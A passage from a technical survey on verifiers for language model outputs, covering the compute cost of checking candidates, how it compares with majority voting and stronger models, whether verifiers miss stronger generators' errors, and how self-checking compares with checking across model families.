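Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, proved how large this saving can be. They measure cost by the expected number of calls to the generator, with one call per token. In their simplest example, the generator picks 0 or 1 at random at each of $D$ positions, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Writing whole strings until one passes takes $2^D D$ calls on average. Checking each token and redrawing it if it fails takes $2D$ calls on average, because each position needs an average of two attempts. For $D = 20$, that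 is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

The proof assumes a perfect process verifier, which always correctly determines whether an unfinished text can still be completed acceptably. Determining this is easy for a string of zeros but can be very hard when the text is itself a mathematical proof. Every step so far may be valid even though no further steps would complete the proof, and recognising this may be as hard as finding a proof.

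Botta and colleagues also tested an imperfect verifier. They asked CodeLlama 7B, a code model from 2023, to write test cases for a short Python function. Their verifier was a single trained layer that took the generator's internal activations as input after every token. When it predicted that an error was very likely, the system erased the last four tokens and replaced them with the most likely ones, up to four times per answer. The share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0 to 71.4 percent, with 3 percent more generated tokens. The standard error of the lower figure is 4.2 points, so the gain is uncertain. A method that wrote eight versions of each line and kept the best one scored 55.9 percent and used more than three times as many tokens.

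Small errors by a process verifier can add up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the verifier slightly overrates any partial text that ends in a certain letter. If it overrates by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the error in the distribution of finished texts grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ for a text of $H$ steps, until the distribution is badly wrong. The paper's remedy lets the generator move backwards as well as forwards, with probabilities that depend on the verifier's scores. This stops the errors from accumulating if the scores are always within a fixed factor of the truth and the check on the finished text is exact. But the number of moves grows roughly with the square of the length, so the method saves much less computation than a perfect verifier would.

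### Long runs by software agents

An agent that fixes software bugs works in steps such as opening a file, editing it or running tests. It rereads the history of its work before each step, so its own reading cost already grows faster than the number of steps. Checking adds to that. Zou and colleagues let $x$ be the cost of what the agent reads in an ordinary run and $y$ the cost of what it writes. Running the agent $n$ times and picking the best run costs $n(x+y)$ plus the cost of choosing. The alternative is to generate $n$ possible actions at some steps and let a verifier pick one before the agent acts, which costs about

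$$(1-z)\big[(x+y) + c(n-1)(\alpha x+y) + c(x+\beta y)\big].$$

The three terms in the large brackets cover the ordinary run, the extra actions and the verifier's work. Here $c$ is the share of steps the system checks, $\alpha$ is the price of cached text relative to new text, $\beta$ is the verifier's writing cost relative to the agent's, and $z$ is the fraction by which better choices shorten the run. Deciding which steps to check costs extra.

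In one of their examples, reading costs four times as much as writing, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 2. With three candidate actions, and if checking doesn't shorten the run, checking every step costs 2.9 times as much as an ordinary run, and checking one step in 20 costs 1.1 times as much. Full checking would have to make runs 66 percent shorter to offset its added cost, but the largest reduction they observed was 19 percent.

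They then measured the costs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with MiniMax-M2.7, a 2026 model, as the agent:

| Method | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Best of three whole runs | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Three actions compared at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Actions compared at 3.4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 |

MiniMax-M2.7 was its own verifier in the second and third rows. The last row used a trained 4-billion-parameter model to score each proposed action, and alternatives were generated only when the score was low. The reported variation is about one point in either direction, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in tasks solved. Zou and colleagues counted the small model's cost as zero, but it scores an action at every step, so the true cost is somewhat above 1.09.

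The cost of checking also depends on how the verifier compares the alternatives. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter agent eight candidate actions at every step of its work in a computer terminal, and used the same model as the verifier. Ranking all eight together takes one call, scoring them separately takes eight, and comparing every pair takes 28. Over a whole run, the verifier wrote about 600 tokens for joint ranking, 7,000 for separate scoring and 126,000 for pairwise comparison. The agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks without a verifier, 51.0 percent with joint ranking and 54.8 percent with pairwise comparison. When the verifier gave only its preference for each pair, without written reasoning, the total token cost fell by 21 percent and the agent solved slightly more tasks.

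### Checks that barely depend on length

Some verifiers don't need to read the answer. Multiplying two proposed factors of a large number takes the same time whether the generator needed 50 lines or 50 pages to find them. Running a program on a set of tests takes as long as the program takes to finish, which depends little on its number of lines. Even a two-line loop can run forever, so verifiers that run programs need a time limit.

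These checks avoid rereading, and they don't need repeated votes because they normally give the same result every time. A proof checker such as Lean must process every line, but it uses little compute and is consistent enough to need only one pass. Neither kind of check makes correct candidates more common, so a long program may still take many attempts. A longer program also tends to do more things, so someone has to write more tests to cover them all.

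## When is verification worth its cost?

The money spent on checking could instead buy more candidates, or one answer from a stronger model. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same total budget. Many comparisons only give them the same number of candidates, which leaves out the cost of the verdicts.

### Written verdicts against more votes

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made this comparison for generative verifiers, using the same model to write the candidates and to check them. They counted cost in units of one candidate. If a verdict takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as a candidate, then $S$ candidates with $V$ verdicts each cost

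$$C = S(1 + \lambda V).$$

For the trained verifiers, $\lambda$ was 2, because a verdict that works through a solution step by step tends to be longer than the solution. A budget of 33 units is then enough for 33 candidates and a majority vote, 11 candidates with one verdict each, or 3 candidates with five verdicts each.

On 128 MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 verdicts per candidate matched majority vote using a quarter as many candidates. That sounds efficient, but each of those candidates cost 65 units, so the total was about 16 times higher. With better splits between candidates and verdicts, verification still needed 8 times the compute to match majority vote. The other settings varied a lot:

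| Model and benchmark | Compute needed to match majority vote | Compute needed for a larger gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times, for 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times, for almost double |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times, for 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times, for 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA Diamond | not reported | 256 times, for 2.5% |
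| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times, for 2.5% |

The paper's summary speaks of "up to 8×", but that is the figure for the first row, and Qwen 2.5 7B needed 64 times.

Majority vote works better at small budgets because it improves quickly with the first few dozen candidates. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, it levelled off at around 128 candidates, and after that only a verifier could find the correct answers that were in the minority. Verification therefore helped most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30 percent on the hardest level of MATH.

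These multiples will probably fall as verifiers improve. Single verdicts were so noisy that good results usually required at least 32 verdicts per candidate. Training Llama 3.1 8B on verdicts written by GPT-4o cut the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16. QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model in the study, had some of the smallest multiples without this training.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget between candidates and verdicts once verification is worthwhile. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of candidates grew with the budget $C$ as $C^{0.57}$, and the best number of verdicts per candidate grew as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the system should generate 3.7 times as many candidates and 2.5 times as many verdicts for each. For the other two models they fitted, the best split favoured candidates even more. All three fits used MATH, so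 the exponents may not hold for other tasks.

### Step-by-step checks against more votes

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate verifier built from open models. One model rewrites an answer as a series of steps, each with a justification, and other models judge the steps. The system then either certifies the answer or declines to give one. In three runs over 100 GPQA questions, it certified 35 percent of attempts, and 87.6 percent of the certified answers were right. Without verification, 56.3 percent of first answers were right.

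Voting can also leave questions unanswered if it gives an answer only when the candidates agree. The verifier wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per question and the generator wrote 5,284 per candidate, so verifying one question took about as many tokens as generating eight candidates. When all eight had to agree, voting answered 35 of the 100 questions and got 29 right, or 82.9 percent. The verifier's accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the study doesn't establish which method is better.

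Counting only written tokens also favours the verifier, which read another 71,628 tokens per question, while the generator read 795 per candidate. If read and written tokens counted equally, the budget would allow 19 candidates. With 30 candidates, which use 1.57 times the verifier's total tokens, all the candidates that gave an answer agreed on 41 questions, and they were right on 92.7 percent of those.

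Much of the verifier's budget went to answers that no judge saw. In a separate diagnostic run on 100 questions, 88 finished without a technical error. The rewriting model failed to produce a valid series of steps in 52 of those and rejected the answer in another 15, so 67 answers never reached a judge. A decline from this system is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Better rewriting may be the easiest improvement. When Gupta and colleagues changed only the rewriting model, the share of certified attempts rose from 14.5 to 30 percent, although the two sets of runs also used different sampled answers.

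Unlike a vote, the verifier also returns an argument that a person can inspect. But outside models that audited the certified arguments without the answer key accepted only 61 to 68 percent of them. In 25 of 105 cases, the main auditor rejected the argument even though the answer was right. No human checked these audits, and the auditors saw shortened versions of the arguments, so some rejections may be mistakes.

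### Scores in place of written verdicts

Generative verification uses most of its computation to write out verdicts, which a scoring model doesn't do. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a scoring model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and used it to choose among 32 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Scoring added 2 percent to the computation used to write the solutions, while having a 32-billion-parameter verifier write one verdict per solution added about 155 percent. The scoring model needed less computation partly because it was small and partly because it read only the final solution, not the generator's long reasoning before it.

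On AIME 2025, the score alone chose worse than majority vote, with 60.8 percent accuracy against 66.6. Combining the two gave 69.1 percent. The combination groups the candidates by final answer and picks the answer $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_a - \alpha \frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1},$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the average score of the $n_a$ candidates that reach this answer, $N$ is the number of candidates, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The second term penalises answers with little support. With 32 candidates, an answer that only one of them reaches needs an average score 0.76 higher than an answer that 16 of them reach. If scores run from 0 to 1, a single overrated candidate will rarely win.

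Montgomery and colleagues report that this beat written verdicts by up to 15.3 points in the same running time. That comparison is lopsided because, in the 13.8 minutes allowed, the system using written verdicts had time for only one candidate and two verdicts on it, so it had nothing to choose from. When it had time for four candidates, it trailed by 2.8 points, and above 22.5 minutes it did better.

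### When candidates can't vote

These comparisons all depend on final answers that a program can match. Gupta and colleagues chose GPQA for the voting test because its answers are letters. Even short mathematical answers take some extra work to match, since 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Biographies and proofs almost never match word for word, so there is usually no majority.

Exact matching works much less well on longer programs. In *Reward Models Enable Scalable Code Verification by Trading Accuracy for Throughput*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) removed programs with syntax errors and then picked the program that appeared most often in exactly the same form. This solved 83 percent of problems on GSM8K, where programs are usually a few lines long, but less than 3 percent on CodeContests, where running all the tests on the same candidates solved 21 percent. The contest problems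 are also much harder, so length isn't the only cause of the drop.

Wang and colleagues' claim-by-claim vote works on long texts, but it is a compute-intensive form of verification, taking 1,530 model calls for ten biographies with 17 claims each.

When a majority vote isn't practical, a verifier only has to beat a single answer. On AIME 2025, Montgomery and colleagues' scoring model was almost 6 points less accurate than majority vote, but 9 points more accurate than a single answer, which was right 51.9 percent of the time. Only the second comparison would matter to a team that generates long reports. The team would still have to pay for 32 candidates to get that gain, and the same money might buy one answer from a better model.

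### One answer from a stronger model

Suppose a strong model costs 8 units per answer and is right 70 percent of the time. A weak model costs 1 unit and is right 40 percent of the time on every question. A verifier accepts 90 percent of the weak model's correct candidates, and the system returns a random accepted one. With the same 8 units, the weak model and verifier reach these accuracies:

| Cost of one check | Candidates | Verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers |
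|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4 | 64% | 76% |
| 3 units | 2 | 53% | 57% |

Only the verifier that is both cheap and strict beats the strong model. The lenient verifier would lose to the strong model at any budget, because the wrong answers it accepts limit its accuracy to at most 67 percent.

In the best-known result in favour of small models with verifiers, from Cobbe and colleagues, the small models used more computation per question than the large one. Writing and scoring 100 candidates with the 6-billion-parameter models took roughly seven times as much computation as writing one answer with the 175-billion-parameter model. The small models might still be cheaper to train and easier to run.

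Extra samples also help less because questions vary in difficulty. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer for 96 percent of them. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second weak model helps only a little, since it tends to fail on the same problems. Mixing Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B would add about 5 points if their failures were independent, but the measured gain was 1.6 points.

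Iyengar also compared rules for spending a fixed budget, including one that always samples from the strongest model. On MATH, with a simulated verifier, this rule did about 12 points worse on average than the best plan in hindsight. The smallest budgets were too small for one answer from Llama-3-70B, which used about eight times as much of the budget as one from the 8B model. At one such budget, three checked candidates from the 8B model reached 36 percent. At large budgets, the rule was close to the best plan.

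On CodeContests, with real tests as the verifier, always using the strongest model scored less than one point below the best plan. It was the best plan if the price per token was the same for every model size or rose with the square root of model size. The choice between a strong model and a weak model with a verifier can therefore depend as much on a provider's prices as on the verifier. However, the strongest model in these experiments also got several attempts and a verifier whenever the budget allowed, so the results provide little evidence about a single unchecked answer.

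### Planning from a small trial

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a trial on questions with known answers to choose a plan, which consists of a generator and a number $k$ of verdicts per candidate. The system draws perhaps 32 candidates per question and records which are correct and which the verifier accepts. If a candidate costs $c$ and a verdict costs $v$, a budget $B$ covers about $B/(c + kv)$ candidates. SPLIT predicts each plan's success from the measured correctness and acceptance rates, including how they vary between questions, and picks the plan with the best prediction.

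The table shows how far several rules fell below the plan that was best in hindsight when applied to new questions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated the candidates, one of eight language models gave each verdict, and a verdict cost as much as a candidate.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from a trial | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |
| One verdict per candidate | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
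| Nine verdicts per candidate | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |
| Exponents from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 points | 1.20 points |

Extra verdicts were wasted on MATH-500, because the judges mostly made the same mistakes. They were worthwhile on GPQA, but nine for every candidate was too many. The rule based on Singhi and colleagues' exponents did well on mathematics, where the exponents were fitted, and less well on science. Iyengar had to adapt the rule to a different kind of verifier, so these results only test how well the exponents transfer.

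SPLIT skipped verification for software agents that made only one attempt per issue. With two attempts it used a lenient threshold, and with four or more it used a stricter one.

A trial needs correct labels, which are expensive to produce for long text, as the labelling of Hard2Verify showed. The method is therefore most practical where answers are easy to grade, which is also where majority vote works best.

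### Checking only some of the candidates

A system can often save more by skipping checks than by making each one more efficient. Rejection sampling skips checks by stopping at the first accepted candidate. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, rejection sampling succeeded about as often as a fixed plan and used 5 to 25 percent less of the budget.

Cheap filters can also remove bad candidates before an expensive check. Orlanski and colleagues ran only the first few tests on each program and then ranked the survivors with a scoring model. This kind of filter never removes a correct program, because a program that fails one test would also fail the full set. Across their datasets, filtering with ten tests and then scoring was 11.65 times faster than running every test and 8.33 percent less accurate. Their results on CodeContests, with programs from Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, show where the benefit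 came from:

| Method | Problems solved | Programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model only | 6.4% | 23 |
| Ten tests, then the most common program | 17.1% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then the scoring model | 18.1% | 66 |
| All tests | 20.7% | 3 |

The ten tests produced most of the gain. The scoring model added one point while halving the speed, and on HumanEval it lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 89.6 percent. These results are good evidence for filtering but only weakly support scoring the answers that remain.

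How selective a system should be depends on what it costs to write a candidate. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the best rule for a system that can score every candidate cheaply but must pay for a reliable check. Let $c$ be the cost of writing and scoring a candidate, $v$ the cost of a check, and $h(R)$ the chance that a candidate with score $R$ is correct. The system should check a candidate only if this chance is above a threshold $\tau$, which solves

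$$v \, \mathbb{E}[\max(h(R) - \tau, 0)] = \tau c.$$

The expected cost of finding a correct answer is then $v/\tau$.

Suppose 20 percent of candidates get a high score, and half of those are correct, compared with 5 percent of the rest. If generating a candidate costs 1 unit and checking it costs 10, a candidate is worth checking only if its chance of being correct is at least one third. Checking only high-scoring candidates finds a correct answer for 30 units on average, compared with 79 for checking every candidate. If generating a candidate costs 100 units, perhaps because it is very long, the threshold falls to about 1 percent, so checking every candidate costs less than discarding the low-scoring ones.

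In practice, the system doesn't know these chances in advance. Dughmi and colleagues' method, ADAP, starts with a few candidates, checks those with the highest scores, and increases both numbers until a check succeeds. They prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times the minimum if a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. This bound holds for both easy and hard questions, and the measured costs were much closer to the minimum than the bound guarantees. On programming problems with candidates from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the cheapest fixed plan that also solved every problem cost 5.5 times as much as ADAP. On competition mathematics, it cost 2.9 times as much.

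These savings apply only to questions that the generator can solve. The researchers left out 33 of the 60 mathematics problems because none of 512 candidates was correct. Without a preset limit, ADAP would never stop on such a problem. The mathematics test also checked answers against the official key, which a real user wouldn't have.

A system can also choose between verifiers. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026), each answer goes to one of two small verifiers, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The verifier accepts answers with high scores and rejects those with low ones. For scores in between, the system runs an expensive check, which on MATH was a verdict from GPT-4o. It learns from these checks which small verifier to use and where to set the thresholds.

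On 400 MATH problems with answers from GPT-4o-mini, this method reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 67.8 and 69.8 percent for systems that always used the same small verifier. Its false acceptance rate was 16 percent, compared with 77 and 58 percent. It reportedly used the equivalent of 0.31 expensive checks per answer, compared with 0.37 and 0.34. However, the paper's figures for how often each verifier was used imply about 0.36, so the saving on this dataset is doubtful.

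Routing may not be the main source of the accuracy gain either. Hajihashemi and Shen also gave their system the share of other candidates that agreed with each answer, which the earlier single-verifier method doesn't use. The small verifiers gave even wrong MATH answers an average score above 0.8, so this agreement probably helped a lot. Agreement can't be measured as easily for long free-form answers.

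## Do the errors of stronger generators escape weaker verifiers?

Most of the calculations so far use a single correct acceptance rate and a single false acceptance rate for the verifier, but a real verifier's rates vary with the generator. If a verifier misses more errors as generators improve, a check that is worth running with today's generator may add almost nothing with the next one.

### Fifteen models as generators and verifiers

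Zhou and colleagues tested this with 14 open models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model also acted as a generative verifier, judging one answer at a time. The researchers used eight answers from each set of 64, four right and four wrong where possible, so that a strong generator's answers wouldn't seem easy to judge just because most of them were right.

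To compare generators on the same problems, they measured missed errors only on problems that all 15 models got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer from each model per problem.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false acceptance rate rose from 32 to 83 percent. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its likelihood ratio would fall from about 3 to 1.2. Nearly all the verifiers, including the strong ones, showed the same trend in all three subject areas, so the errors of stronger generators are harder for verifiers in general to catch.

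Verifiers made far fewer mistakes on correct answers. Most accepted more than 70 percent of them, and close to all when the generator was strong. The fall in rejections of wrong answers also appeared with two verifiers trained to reason at length, with a 235-billion-parameter verifier and with two other prompts.

As a result, verification helped weak and medium-strength generators most. When GPT-4o verified answers to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 points. Across whole subject areas, verification usually closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

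### What makes a strong model's errors hard to catch

In one problem, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those cases as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A verifier can reject this solution without knowing that the right answer is 13/18, because the solution contradicts itself.

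Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers in 98,782 wrong answers. These errors became rarer as the generators improved. In the answers they read, a strong model tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, leaving no contradiction for the verifier to find.

Training may also make wrong answers more convincing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well three small commercial models could judge an answer from its written explanation. One comparison used wrong answers that a judge had accepted without seeing an explanation. These were answers to GSM8K questions from Tulu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, at different stages of its training. When shown the explanations, the judges caught 71.7 percent of the wrong answers produced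 after the model had learned from example answers, but only 60.2 percent of those produced after further training on preferences between answers. The researchers suspect that this further training made the explanations more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

They also compared seven models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, on five benchmarks. Explanations from the most accurate models tended to help the judges least, mainly because the judges missed more of those models' errors. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result but is weaker evidence. The models made their mistakes on different questions, and a model that gets 95 percent of 200 questions right supplies only ten wrong answers. The judges also had to give these verdicts without reasoning first.

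### Other explanations for the pattern

Faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern. If the key to a problem is wrong, a strong generator will often give the correct answer, the benchmark will count it as an error, and a verifier that rightly accepts it will appear to have missed an error. The rule for choosing problems makes this more likely, because even the best model seems to fail a problem with a wrong key.

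But wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the effect. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B rejects 68 percent of real errors from any generator and accepts every correct answer. Its rejection rate for Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would fall to 17 percent only if three quarters of them were actually right. If one in five were right, the rate would fall only to 54 percent. Krumdick and colleagues did find that 15 of 40 reference answers in the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench were wrong or had invalid reasoning, but GPT-4 wrote those answers, and MT-Bench isn't among the 12 benchmarks here.

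The choice of problems can't explain the difference between generators either, since all of them were tested on the same ones. But the 17 percent figure comes from problems that even strong models get wrong at least occasionally, so it may not apply to a user's ordinary questions.

A more serious possibility is that generators and verifiers share mistakes. In the comparison above, a Qwen model checks another Qwen model and a Llama model, so some of the gap may arise because the two Qwen models make similar mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, reports that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had written it. Different models share mistakes too, like the nine judges whose verdicts were worth only about two independent votes. However, verifiers from other families showed the same trend, which resemblance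 to Qwen can't explain. If the errors that strong generators still make are ones that most models would make, those errors do escape the verifier.

The unit-test results of Stroebl and colleagues don't contradict this, because the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and has the false acceptance rates above, 32 percent for a weak generator and 83 percent for a strong one. If the weak generator is right 20 percent of the time, 44 percent of its accepted answers are right, a gain of 24 points. If the strong generator is right 80 percent of the time, the gain is only 3 points, but 83 percent of its accepted answers are right.

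### Checking by solving the problem again

Verifiers also reject correct answers, particularly on hard problems. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random one back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. The bags match if he returns either of those two, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected Qwen's answer because it didn't match.

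Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. This figure doesn't show how many rejections the mistakes caused. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the mistakes, following instructions to count any false mathematical or logical statement as one.

A simple model shows when this way of checking works. Suppose that on a given question the verifier finds the right answer with probability $q$, and accepts a candidate only if the two answers match. When both are wrong, they match with probability $m$. Then

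$$a = q, \qquad f = (1-q)m, \qquad \frac{a}{f} = \frac{q}{(1-q)m}.$$

A verifier that solves the question only 30 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 8.6 if wrong answers rarely match ($m = 0.05$). It rejects 70 percent of the correct candidates, but its acceptance is strong evidence that a candidate is correct. If half of the wrong answers match, the ratio drops to 0.86, and acceptance becomes weak evidence that the candidate is wrong. A verifier that always gets $200 on the bicycle question would accept candidates A, C and D and reject B, the only correct one.

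A verifier's wrong answer is more likely to match a generator's when the question has few options. If a verifier always picks a wrong option out of three, it rejects every correct candidate and accepts half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25 percent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such matches explain why some verifiers scored below 50 percent, worse than guessing, on their hardest reasoning questions.

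More direct evidence comes from Krumdick and colleagues, who tested four judges besides GPT-4o and varied the reference answer each received. The table, from the April 2026 revision of their paper, shows how well the judges agreed with human experts about whether an answer was correct. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Questions it had solved | Questions it had failed | Failed questions, with a human-written answer |
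|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Every judge was worse at grading the questions it had failed, although for Yi the difference is within the margin of error. When given a human-written answer, all five judges graded those questions better than they had graded the ones they could solve without that help. So the failed questions were not especially hard to grade for a judge that knew the answer.

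In a separate task, GPT-4o judged which of two responses was correct. When it received its own earlier solution as a reference, its agreement with the experts rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had solved, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had failed. These results don't rule out that a verifier could work by ignoring its own answer and looking for a faulty step.

### Solving well is not enough

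Across all problems, models that solved more also verified better, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship was different when Zhou and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty, defined as the share of all 15 models' attempts that succeeded.

On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, with success rates of 40 to 50 percent, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, with a correlation above 0.9. But verification improved much less than solving. Qwen3-32B solved about 80 percent of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75 percent as a verifier, while a model that solved about 50 percent had a balanced accuracy of about 70 percent.

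On harder problems, with success rates of 20 to 30 percent, balanced accuracy levelled off as verifiers got better at solving the problems themselves. Qwen3-32B solved about 60 percent of them and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 percent, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70 percent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that neither model solved these problems well enough for extra ability to improve its verification. If so, a newer model that solves the same problems easily may verify them more accurately.

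On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. A verifier that solves problems as accurately as the generator therefore won't necessarily verify answers well.

GPT-4o did little better than Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators. In those cases each verifier usually raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, so nearly matching GPT-4o wasn't much of a success for the small model. With the strongest generator on the reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of the wrong answers than GPT-4o did, but each rejected fewer than half.

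A model can be much better than another at writing proofs without being better at grading them. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad earned 65.7 percent of the points on a set of advanced proof problems, while OpenAI's o3 earned 20.5 percent. Both models also graded 1,000 solutions as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect, without a reference solution. The gold-medal system chose the same category as the human graders 50.2 percent of the time, and o3 did so 54.0 percent.

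That is above the 25 percent that guessing would score, since the four grades were about equally common. Calling a correct proof "almost correct" also counted as an error, so the score doesn't mean that the system accepted half of the bad proofs. Luong and colleagues measured how far each grade was from the human one on the seven-point scale. The gold-medal system did best, with an average error of 1.3 points against 1.4 for o3. Being better at writing proofs made it at most slightly better at grading them.

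*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well leading models from mid-2026 write proofs with how well they judge them. The models wrote proofs for university-level problems and separately judged 888 model-written proofs that mathematicians had already checked. In the table, the first column of figures shows scores on doctoral-level problems, which an automatic grader assigned.

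| Model | Proof-writing score | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.9 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0 | 78.1% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.9 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8 | 94.0% | 51.0% | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.2 | 95.2% | 61.3% | 1.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote far better proofs than gpt-oss-120b, but the two were nearly identical as verifiers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same proof-writing score as Claude but accepted less than half as many invalid proofs as Claude did. These verification results probably partly reflect how strict each model is by default, which a different prompt or a rule for combining several verdicts could change. The false acceptance rates are higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues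 selected proofs on which a smaller verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed.

They then looked at the 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests. Across 11 models, proof-writing scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the share of invalid proofs that a model rejected for the right reasons, which supports the objection that less capable verifiers miss more errors. But the correlation with accepting valid proofs was −0.49, so better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs. The correlation with a score that combines both abilities was only 0.21. In the full set, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated something minor, such as a conventional omission, as a real error.

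Kong and colleagues also argue that a model can miss errors it rarely makes. Structural errors, such as an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step, caused 2 of GPT-5.5's own 94 failed proofs but appeared in 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted. Those counts alone don't show that GPT-5.5 is bad at spotting structural errors, because it may have caught most of them if they were common among all the invalid proofs it checked.

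## Can a model check its own answers, or is a different model needed?

A verifier can be as capable as the generator and still be useless if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a generator and two verifiers would each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Each verifier checks the generator's answers by solving the questions again and accepting the answers that match its own. The first verifier makes the same 20 mistakes as the generator, so it accepts all 100 answers. The second makes its mistakes on 20 other questions, so it accepts 60 answers, all of them correct. Real pairs of models fall somewhere in between, and a model that checks its own answers is likely to be closer to the first case.

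### Checks within and across model families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine datasets covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. The models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family (such as Qwen3) and those of models in other families.

Self-checking gave the smallest verifier gain, and checking answers from other model families gave the largest. For the strongest families, the gain from self-checking was close to zero. Models that were better at solving the questions accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. In both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, training models to reason weakened self-checking and improved checking across families.

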